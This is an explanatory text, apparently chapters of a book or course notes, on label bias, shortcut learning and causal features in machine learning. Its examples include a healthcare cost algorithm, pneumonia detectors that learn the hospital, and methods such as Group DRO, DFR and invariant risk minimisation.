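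At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The algorithm did not use race as a feature.

The disparity came from the algorithm's choice of target. It used one year's insurance claims to predict the next year's medical costs, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the next year's costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, costs were $1,801 a year lower for Black patients than for White patients. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis.

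Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Poorer patients may have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, even with insurance. Doctors may treat Black patients differently. Black patients also have less trust in the health system, which some researchers attribute to the Tuskegee study and other bad experiences. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, those with a Black doctor took up more preventive care.

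On a causal graph, two routes lead into cost:

Need → cost

Race → access to care → cost

In a 2020 *Nature* article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus single out access to care as a variable that modellers must account for even when they do not observe it. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $1,000 of care for a patient with good access and $750 for a patient with poor access. A patient with good access and three conditions will then cost $3,000, and so will a patient with poor access and four. A perfect cost model gives both patients the same score, so predicting cost more accurately would not remove the difference in illness between patients with equal scores.

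To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those identified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year to be predicted, which no algorithm could know in advance, so this increase does not show the effect of fixing the algorithm, although people often quote it that way.

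A second experiment gives a more realistic figure. The researchers trained three new models on the same features, again without race, varying only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
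| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, which still accounted for a large part of total spending. Doctors' judgement had corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

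The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the researchers and the company changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

### How far the choice of features can help

A model trained on cost learns to predict cost rather than need, whichever features it uses, but the choice of features can increase or reduce the harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two cost models on synthetic patient data released by Obermeyer and colleagues. One used all 150 available features. The other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs, race, sex and age. For every programme size, the smaller model selected more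 patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

Their explanation is clearest in an example about policing. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person is more likely to be arrested again, but has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person will probably also offend less in future. Using neighbourhood as a feature therefore improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of crime. In general, a developer should leave out a feature if, with the other features held fixed, it is correlated with the recorded target in one direction and with the true outcome in the other.

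Applying this rule requires some knowledge of the true outcome, which the developer often lacks. The smaller health model also still predicts cost. It gives equal scores to people with the same recorded illnesses, but it ranks illnesses by how much hospitals usually spend on them.

A count of chronic conditions still depends on access to care, because each condition has to be diagnosed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis among the ways medical data can disadvantage vulnerable groups. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, changing the prediction target helped but left some of the bias in place. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested AEquity, a method designed to find the least biased of several possible targets from a small sample, though it is limited to outcomes that have been recorded.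 The test on the cost case compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.

### Unfair predictions from fair labels

A model can become unfair even when its target is unbiased. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) ask when a model adds a disparity that is absent from its labels, the recorded outcomes it learns from. They take the absolute gap between two groups' average predictions and subtract the absolute gap between the groups' average labels. If the result is positive, the model has introduced unfairness by this measure.

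One cause is rounding a probability to yes or no. Suppose that 51% of applicants with a maths degree pass a hiring test, compared with 49% of those with a statistics degree, and that 80% of the men have maths degrees and 80% of the women have statistics degrees. The pass rates of men and women then differ by only 1.2 percentage points. But a model that must predict pass or fail as accurately as possible predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. It therefore predicts a pass for 80% of the men and 20% of the women.

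Predicting probabilities avoids the problem in that example, but not always. In another example, a model predicts the result of a final music test from an earlier test. Men and women are equally talented and do equally well in the final, so the labels are fair. The early test is unfair to women, because all talented men pass it but only 90% of talented women do. Without knowing a student's sex, the best model gives a probability of 0.905 to anyone who passed the early test and about 0.1 to anyone who failed. Since fewer women passed, their average prediction is 0.04 lower than men's.

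If the model also knows the student's sex, it can allow for the unfair test. A woman who failed now gets 0.14, because she may be a talented woman whom the test missed, and the two groups' averages become equal. Ashurst and colleagues prove that, in general, supplying the protected attribute removes any incentive to introduce such a gap, provided that the training rewards the model for predicting the average outcome given its features. The result concerns group averages, and some individuals get lower predictions. A woman who passed the early test gets 0.903 instead of 0.905. The gap can return if someone rounds the predictions to pass or fail.

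The proof covers the best possible predictor, and real models fall short of that. Meeting the graphical conditions for introduced unfairness also doesn't guarantee that it occurs. Between 16% and 20% of randomly generated models that met the conditions had an introduced gap of more than 0.01, depending on the error measure used in training.

Their measure can also miss unfairness that moves from one feature to another. Suppose human reviewers value maths and statistics degrees equally, at 5 points, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. If 80% of mathematicians are men and 80% of statisticians are women, a model that sees only the degree learns to give mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. The average gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points to 0.72, so the model seems to have reduced the unfairness. But it now penalises a statistics degree, which the reviewers never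 did, and this lowers the scores of men who studied statistics too.

Adding race, the protected attribute, as an input would not have fixed the care-management algorithm. Its labels were costs, which were a biased measure of need, so the model would have reproduced the effect of unequal access on costs at least as accurately.

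## Chest X-rays: learning the hospital instead of the disease

The two hospital risk scores took their features from columns of recorded data, so a doctor could find the asthma feature and question it. A neural network that reads X-rays instead builds its own features from the pixels, and those features can reveal where the X-ray was taken as well as what is wrong with the patient.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They trained a standard image network to detect pneumonia using images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept Indiana's images for testing. The table gives each network's AUC for telling images with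 pneumonia from those without.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on a mixture of the two, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's. The mixture was easier because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images but only 20% of the others. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the mixture.

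Telling the hospitals apart doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai, who already knows where the patient is. On Mount Sinai's images, adding the NIH data raised the AUC only from 0.802 to 0.805. The jointly trained network did better in Indiana than the other two, so pooling the data didn't necessarily make it worse, but the AUC of 0.931 greatly overstated how well it would work elsewhere.

To test whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of each set overall, but the rate at each hospital varied from set to set.

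| Rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from those hospitals. As the rates moved apart, its AUC rose on the training hospitals' patients and fell in Indiana. The growing gap between the two AUCs is solid evidence that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and each AUC measured there has a margin of error of almost 0.1.

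### The metal marker

Technicians place a small metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and its appearance differs between hospitals. The causal graph has two branches:

Hospital → marker

Hospital → pneumonia → lung pattern

The hospital is a common cause of the marker and of how often pneumonia appears in the data, so the marker and pneumonia are correlated although neither causes the other. Pneumonia does cause the lung pattern. If a technician in Indiana started using Mount Sinai's tokens, the patients' lungs would not change, but a network that relied on the tokens would predict pneumonia more often.

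"Hospital" stands for several things in this graph. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas Indiana's were all of outpatients. The criteria for a positive label were also broader at Mount Sinai, where a case counted if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Part of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% therefore comes from the labelling rather than the patients.

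Zech and colleagues saw the metal token in heatmaps from a second network, which they had trained to name the hospital, but people often retell the study as the discovery that a pneumonia detector relied on the token. For example, Delzer and Bender (2026) write in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a pneumonia model based its predictions on hospital-specific markers. The second network named the hospital correctly for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images, and it didn't need the token to do so. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. The prevalence experiment shows that the pneumonia detectors used the hospital, but nobody showed which part of the image they used to recognise it, and cropping out the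 token would probably have changed little.

Training on scans from a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network correctly identified whether Mount Sinai scans came from the inpatient or emergency department in all 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient scans and 32.8% in the emergency scans. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency scans were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

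Testing a network at more hospitals would not reveal every shortcut. A chest tube is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so it often appears in images labelled with that condition. A network that detects tubes could do well wherever doctors use them, but miss a collapsed lung in a new emergency patient who has not had one fitted. As with asthma and intensive care, the records reflect the treatment as well as the illness.

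### Why training finds the marker first

Training adjusts a network in small steps, each of which lowers the loss a little. With the usual loss for yes-or-no questions, each image influences the adjustment in proportion to the probability the network still assigns to the wrong answer.

Suppose that the metal token agrees with the label in 98% of training images and the lung pattern agrees in all of them. At first the network gives every image a probability of 50%, so its prediction differs from the label by 0.5 each time. Training to reduce this error makes the network rely more on both features. But the token looks much the same in every image, while pneumonia varies in position, shape and density, so the network learns to detect the token much sooner.

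Once the network has learned how reliable the marker is, it gives a probability of 98% to whichever answer the marker suggests. Images where the marker is right now push with a strength of only 0.02. Images where it is wrong push with a strength of 0.98, but there are few of them. The average push towards learning the lung pattern is

0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.039

This is about a thirteenth of its initial value. Half of it comes from the 2% of images that are exceptions, and a large network can remove that half by memorising those images, without learning anything general about lungs.

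An earlier paper named this process gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proved that it occurs in a simplified type of network. One feature "starves" another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. In a demonstration with two classes of points on a plane, a slight shift in the data let a straight line separate the classes. The network then stopped using the points' vertical position and used only the horizontal one. Longer training and several standard adjustments did not help, but penalising extreme outputs did, because it keeps the network from relying on one feature so strongly that no error remains from which to learn the other.

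Researchers call the general tendency simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. The researchers also tested the bias on images that had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car in one class, and a 1 above a truck in the other. Four kinds of network reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. When the researchers swapped the photographs at random, the networks' outputs hardly changed, even though a network trained on the photographs alone was right 95.4% of the time.

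In that experiment the digit was also the more reliable clue. Shah and colleagues instead made the simple feature less reliable. It could predict the label 95% of the time, while several complex features could each predict it perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 95% of new cases right. Networks trained without it learned the complex features and got 100% right. So a shortcut can reduce accuracy even on new data of the same kind as the training data.

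LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a similar result for a small network with one hidden layer. The correct label depends on whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, differ. Neither input is informative alone, so the network has to combine them. A third input agrees with the label in most examples. After a very short initial phase, the weight on this third input grows exponentially. Its growth slows once the network confidently classifies the examples where the third input agrees with the label, but by then those examples provide little training signal for learning the real rule. The network ends up right on almost all of them and wrong on almost all the exceptions, even with about as much data as would be enough to learn the rule if there were no shortcut.

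The proof requires exceptions to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when exceptions instead make up a fixed share of the data, the network keeps the shortcut but eventually learns the real rule too, in a separate set of neurons.

Other recent papers also suggest that simplicity bias is less absolute than it appeared with the paired images. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) used the same digits and photographs and found networks that do respond to the photograph, when the top-ranked components of a network are treated as its most important features. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that a network moves to a more complex feature when it has enough data for the gain in accuracy to outweigh the added complexity.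 More data can therefore stop a network from relying on a simple shortcut, but it can do harm if the complex feature is the unreliable one.

The method of adjusting the weights also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained networks on digits with an added pixel as a misleading clue. When the pixel was faint, the standard method, stochastic gradient descent, did better than a newer one called Muon, because stochastic gradient descent favours the dominant feature, which in this case was the digit. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because it learns several features at once.

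### Remedies that need group labels

Researchers often test remedies on Waterbirds, a benchmark that Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds appear against water. Bird type and background define four groups, two of which are small: waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. If these two groups make up 5% of the photographs, a model that uses only the background will be right 95% of the time overall but always wrong in those two groups.

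Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and fixing this problem would lower that average only slightly. Worst-group training, or Group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest. The algorithm gives each group a weight and increases the weights of groups with high losses. This makes the background rule a poor solution, because it fails completely in two groups. But a large network can still memorise the small groups, which lowers their training loss without improving predictions for new birds. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined the method with strong limits on the size of the network's weights and stopped training early.

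Deep feature reweighting, or DFR, retrains only the network's last layer, which combines the features from the earlier layers into a prediction. The developer assembles a small dataset with equal numbers from all four groups, so that the background no longer predicts the bird, and fits the last layer to it. This is quick, but it works only if the earlier layers have already learned to recognise the birds. Preliminary results from LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that they do when exceptions make up a fixed share of the data. Their proof suggests that they may not when exceptions are extremely rare, which could leave the last layer with no useful feature to use.

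Both methods need a group label for each image they use and enough exceptions to learn from. Delzer and Bender tested what happens when exceptions are scarce. Most of their tasks used 1,000 images, with only eight training images and two validation images in each small group. Validation images are used to choose between versions of a model. One task was to find breast cancer in tissue slides from two hospitals whose slides differed in colour. In the harder version, the colour agreed with the label in 98% of images. The uncorrected network classified 99% of the validation images correctly, but only 55.3% of the images in a test set with groups of equal size, and 9.2% in the worst group.

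The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups, with the worst group's accuracy in brackets. In the first three tasks, the misleading cue agreed with the label in 98% of the training images.

| Task and misleading cue | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in tissue; slide colour | 55.3% (9.2%) | 63.2% (23.0%) | 72.6% (53.9%) | 78.7% (45.9%) |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | 51.3% (7.3%) | 57.5% (34.1%) | 56.3% (4.8%) | 79.6% (51.2%) |
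| Blond hair; sex | 72.7% (38.2%) | 73.1% (35.8%) | 73.0% (39.4%) | 79.1% (52.1%) |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5% (48.1%) | 82.7% (70.8%) | 79.2% (66.7%) | 83.9% (66.7%) |

DFR did best on the follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training images instead of eight. The test put DFR at a disadvantage because it had to reuse images from the original training set, which its inventors advise against. The networks had usually memorised those images, which left almost no error to learn from when retraining the last layer. Group DRO also started from a biased network, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training.

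The last column shows results for counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a method from Bender's earlier work. A program alters each image until the network's prediction changes, for instance by making the watermark bolder until the network predicts a smile. A teacher then checks whether the person is smiling. If not, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label, which enlarges the small groups. CFKD needs no group labels, but it had a considerable advantage here because the teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a second network trained on balanced data. In another version of the tissue task, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged and lowered the worst group's accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while DFR and Group DRO both helped. Delzer and Bender also tried two methods that edit a network's internal features, an approach discussed again with the biographies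 and résumés.

With two validation images per small group, a developer can barely tell a good correction from a bad one, because a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender also had trouble finding the groups automatically. They used a tool that clusters heatmaps of what the network relied on, but could not get usable labels for four of their nine datasets. In the watermark task, only 20% of the images that the tool assigned to one of the small groups belonged there. The remedies therefore work worst when exceptions to the shortcut are rarest, which is also when the shortcut is strongest.

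### Race and sex in an image

Some cues in an image track protected attributes. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues reported that AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, note that people cannot yet perceive the features that make this possible. Without knowing which features reveal race, a developer cannot remove them from an X-ray the way they could delete a race column from a table.

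That a network can learn to predict race does not mean that a disease detector uses it, just as the hospital-naming network did not prove that the pneumonia detector used the token. But the incentive is the same whenever the recorded disease rate differs between groups. Suppose a disease affects 30% of one group and 10% of another at the training hospital, and that an ambiguous shadow on the lung is twice as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. For two patients with the same shadow, a network that also reads their group will estimate:

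First group: 0.3 × 2 / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7) = 46%

Second group: 0.1 × 2 / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9) = 18%

If the hospital orders further tests when the estimate is above 40%, it will test the first patient but not the second. It will also miss every sick patient in the second group whose only sign is that shadow. These estimates are correct for the training hospital if its labels are correct. If doctors there had underdiagnosed the second group, the 10% rate would be too low, and the network's estimates for that group would be too low as well. At another hospital where the disease affects 20% of both groups, the correct estimate for both patients would be 33%, but the network would still give 46% and 18%.

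The blond-hair task of Delzer and Bender shows unequal errors of this kind. Sex agreed with hair colour in 98% of the training images. The uncorrected network was right on 80.3% of the test photographs overall, but on only 38.2% in the worst of the four groups formed by sex and hair colour. That group is small, so its errors have little effect on the overall accuracy.

### Better at home, worse away

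Comparisons of many models have usually found that models that are more accurate on data like their training data are also more accurate on outside data. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". Some have taken it as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare, because if networks often relied on fragile cues, one might expect those with the highest accuracy on familiar data to do badly elsewhere.

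Salaudeen and colleagues argue that averaging over the outside data produces much of this pattern. They trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four public collections to decide whether an image showed any abnormality, and then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Accuracy at home and away had a correlation of 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 outside images, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better at home tended to do worse. (An appendix gives a weaker −0.46 for a subset of that size, which is still negative.)

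A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose model A is more accurate than model B on images from the same source as their training data. On the outside images, A gets 70% of the 55,000 right and B gets 72%, while on the remaining 16,433, A gets 95% and B gets 75%. A is then more accurate over all the outside images, by 75.8% to 72.7%, although it is less accurate on the group of 55,000, which makes up more than three quarters of them.

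To find such subsets, the researchers recorded which models classified which outside images correctly. Their method, OODSelect, gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimize the correlation between home accuracy and accuracy on the weighted images. A penalty keeps the total weight close to the chosen subset size.

A search through 71,433 images could find a negative correlation by chance, by collecting images that weak models happened to get right. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose the images, another 20% to select among the results and the last 20% to measure the correlation, since lucky guesses by the first group would not carry over to the last. The correlation was still negative, though weaker, when the models used for choosing and for testing had entirely different architectures. In random subsets of 55,000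 images, the correlation stayed at 0.84. The chosen images also differed from the full set in patients' sex and race, and 68% of them showed a less common type of abnormality around the lungs, compared with 61% overall.

These checks make luck an unlikely explanation, but wrong labels could still contribute. A better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label, and this would hold for new models too. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the images that most models got wrong, which should include many with bad labels, mostly gave correlations near zero. For chest X-rays this is only partly convincing, because the hardest 7,500 images gave a correlation of −0.44. Still, the chosen subsets of about that size reached −0.98, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The researchers did not identify the cue that the better models relied on. The size of the effect also varies a lot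 between tasks. In a benchmark of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had only 250 of 3,929 images.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images and text and can answer questions about images without training for the specific task. The models' accuracy on the home X-rays and their accuracy on the chosen X-rays had a correlation of 0.94. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the models' training data may have included the public X-ray collections, or may not have resembled either set.

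In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked directly for shortcuts in such models. They started with questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had got wrong and kept 124 where a misleading cue seemed responsible, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. The best of 15 models got 37.9% right, below the 40.7% expected from guessing, although the same models scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions. The scores were low partly because the questions were chosen from GPT-4o's failures, which most affected GPT-4o's own score of 15.3%. On newly generated images with the same cues, the best score was 51.5%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

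Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its score on the original questions from 16% to 42%. Further training worked better. A small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family was trained on generated images for some of the cues, and its score on the other cues rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. The model's overall performance fell by 14%, which suggests that some of its ordinary accuracy came from the same shortcuts.

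## Sixteen prediction tasks: do causal features hold up better in new places?

When two researchers compared models on 16 real prediction tasks, those that used every available feature were more accurate than those trained only on causes of the outcome, even in new places. Training only on causes is an obvious remedy for failures like that of the chest X-ray networks, which did worse in Indiana partly because they had learned to recognise hospitals. A theorem supports this idea, and several methods try to find suitable features automatically.

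### The worst-case guarantee

Suppose that a model's features include all the direct causes of an outcome Y, and that Y depends on those causes in the same way in every environment. Everything else can change without limit. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved that the best prediction from the causes alone then has the lowest worst-case error. If error_e(f) is the average squared error of rule f in environment e, then

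causal rule = the f that minimises [the highest error_e(f) over all environments e]

The reason is that for every environment, there is another in which the causes and Y behave exactly as before but all other features are pure noise. The causal rule ignores those features, so it has the same error in both environments. No rule has a lower error in the second environment, so the worst error of any rule that also uses other features is at least as high as the causal rule's.

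The theorem covers any set of features with a stable relation to Y, and the main example is a complete set of direct causes. But the relation must also stay the same in the new environment, and nobody can check that from training data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but doubt that anyone can prove much about unseen environments without a similar one.

The words "without limit" also matter. In the earlier example with a cause X₁ and an effect X₂, the rule that used both had an error of about 0.9, compared with 10 for the rule that used only the cause. If a new environment adds noise of variance v to X₂, the error of the rule that uses both becomes 0.91 + 0.83v. This exceeds 10 only when v is more than about 11, which is 11 times the variance of the original noise in X₂. A developer who expects smaller disturbances should keep X₂. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues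 note in a chapter of *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) that when interventions are bounded, rules other than the causal one can have the lowest worst-case error.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also looked at average error, using an example where one feature is an effect of Y and the strength of that effect varies randomly between environments. If the strength varies around zero, the correlation often changes direction, and leaving the feature out also lowers the average error. If it varies around some other value, leaving the feature out helps only when the variation is large enough.

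### Using several environments to find the causes

The theorem assumes that the developer knows the causes. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) proposed a way to look for them, called invariant causal prediction, which requires data from at least two environments. For every subset of the features, the researcher fits a prediction rule and tests whether the rule and the spread of its errors are the same in all environments. The researcher then discards the subsets that fail and keeps only the features that appear in every remaining subset.

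We can try this on X₁ and X₂. Let the noise in Y always have variance 10, and let X₁ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

| Features used | Best rule and error, X₁ variance 10 | Best rule and error, X₁ variance 20 | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mean of Y; 20 | Mean of Y; 30 | No |
| X₁ | X₁; 10 | X₁; 10 | Yes |
| X₂ | 0.952 × X₂; 0.95 | 0.968 × X₂; 0.97 | No |
| X₁ and X₂ | X₁/11 + 10X₂/11; 0.91 | X₁/11 + 10X₂/11; 0.91 | Yes |

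Two subsets pass, and the only feature in both is X₁, the true cause. The pair {X₁, X₂} passes because neither environment changes how Y produces X₂, so a subset can pass the test even if one of its features is not a cause.

If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% chance that the final list contains only direct causes. The true set of causes passes its test at least 95% of the time, and when it does, no feature outside it can be in every subset that passes. The guarantee requires that no environment involves an intervention on Y itself and, in the basic version, that no hidden variable affects both Y and the features. The list may also be incomplete or empty. With only one environment it is always empty, apart from testing errors, because even the subset with no features passes. Each added feature doubles the number of subsets to test,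 and 25 features have more than 33 million subsets.

Choosing a subset of columns doesn't work for photographs, because no single pixel causes anything. A model trained with invariant risk minimisation, a method from Arjovsky and colleagues, learns its own features instead. In one of their examples, cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. Grass is therefore stronger evidence of a cow in one set than in the other, while a cow's shape is equally good evidence in both. Developers usually shuffle their data together, which hides this difference.

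Let Φ be the part of the model that turns an input into features, w the part that turns features into a prediction, and R_e the average loss in environment e. The method's objective is to

minimise R₁(w, Φ) + R₂(w, Φ) + …, where w must be the best choice for Φ in every environment

This is hard to compute, since checking the condition means solving a separate training problem for each environment. The practical version lets Φ produce the whole prediction, multiplies it by a number w fixed at 1, and adds a penalty:

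minimise the sum over e of R_e(Φ) + λ × [slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1]²

If the slope is not zero, scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in that environment, so the rule is not the best one there. In the original example, σ² sets the variance of both X₁ and the noise in Y. The rule X₁/11 + 10X₂/11 is best when σ² is 10, and its slope there is zero. When σ² is 20, its slope is −1.65, which adds a penalty of 2.7λ. The rule Ŷ = X₁ has a slope of zero in both environments, so with a large enough λ, training selects it despite its larger errors. Invariant causal prediction would reject X₁ here because the spread of its errors changes with σ².

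*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical version can miss the intended invariance even on simple problems, and can do worse in new environments than ordinary training. Success also depends on how the training environments differ. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, compare both methods with their own test for models that are already trained. The two older methods detect spurious features that shift by 1, −1 and 0 in three environments, but the new test misses them. The new test does detect the spurious features when the shifts are −1, 1 and 1, a case that invariant risk minimisation misses.

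### What a robust agent must have learned

Fokoué (2026) argues more broadly, in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, that any learning algorithm with guaranteed performance in new settings must encode causal structure. But one step of the proof treats a feature with an unchanging relation to the outcome as a cause, and such a feature can be an effect, as X₂ in the table above shows.

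Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a more careful result. An agent makes a decision and receives a known payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Someone changes the world and tells the agent how, but the agent cannot practise before deciding. If the agent decides optimally after every change in a very large set, an outsider can reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities from the agent's decisions alone. The set includes interventions on every variable in the environment and random mixtures of those interventions.

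An invented example shows how decisions can reveal causes. A doctor orders a scan whenever a patient is more likely than not to have a disease. Suppose that nobody smokes, and that an outsider gives the disease to a random share q of the patients and tells the doctor what q is. If the doctor starts ordering scans when q reaches 37.5%, the natural risk r must satisfy

0.375 + 0.625 × r = 0.5

so r is 20%. If everybody smokes and the doctor starts at 28.6%, the same calculation gives a risk of 30%. The outsider has learned that smoking raises the risk by 10 percentage points, just by watching when the doctor orders scans.

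If the agent's decisions are only close to optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. The theorem excludes some finely balanced cases. It also covers only decisions that do not change the parts of the world that determine the reward, although Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended.

This result is about what an agent must know, and it does not imply that the agent should ignore everything except causes. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, the outcome causes the features, as when a disease causes symptoms. An agent with a good causal model could rely on the symptoms where they are dependable and discount them elsewhere. Most predictors also face far fewer changes than the theorem requires. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes would encode only part of the causal model.

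### The sixteen tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested causal features on 16 tasks with yes-or-no outcomes in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables with interpretable columns, so the researchers could sort the features by hand. They divided each dataset into domains, or environments, and tested each model on domains left out of its training data.

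The researchers sorted the features using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. A wider "arguably causal" group added features that plausibly affect the outcome, including those that the outcome also affects. In some tasks they also identified features that almost certainly result from the outcome. The table shows five of the tasks.

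| Task | All features | Causal | Arguably causal, including causal | Effects of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 4 | 17 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 11 | 21 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 8 | 36 | – |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 5 | 1,445 | – |

In the diabetes task, the model predicts whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the domains are racial groups. The four causal features are education, former smoking, sex and marital status (marital stress seems to raise the risk). Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. Diet and exercise are also classed as arguably causal, since a diagnosis gives people a reason to change both. The six effects are high blood pressure, high cholesterol, coronary heart disease, heart attack, stroke and having health insurance, which people with diabetes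 have more reason to buy.

In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy both in the training domains and in new ones, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came next, followed by those with only the causal features. Some of these differences are effectively ties. For diabetes, the accuracies differ by only about one percentage point, since a model that always predicts "no" is right about most people. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the more common answer. But the conclusions were the same when the researchers used balanced accuracy, which gives both answers equal weight.

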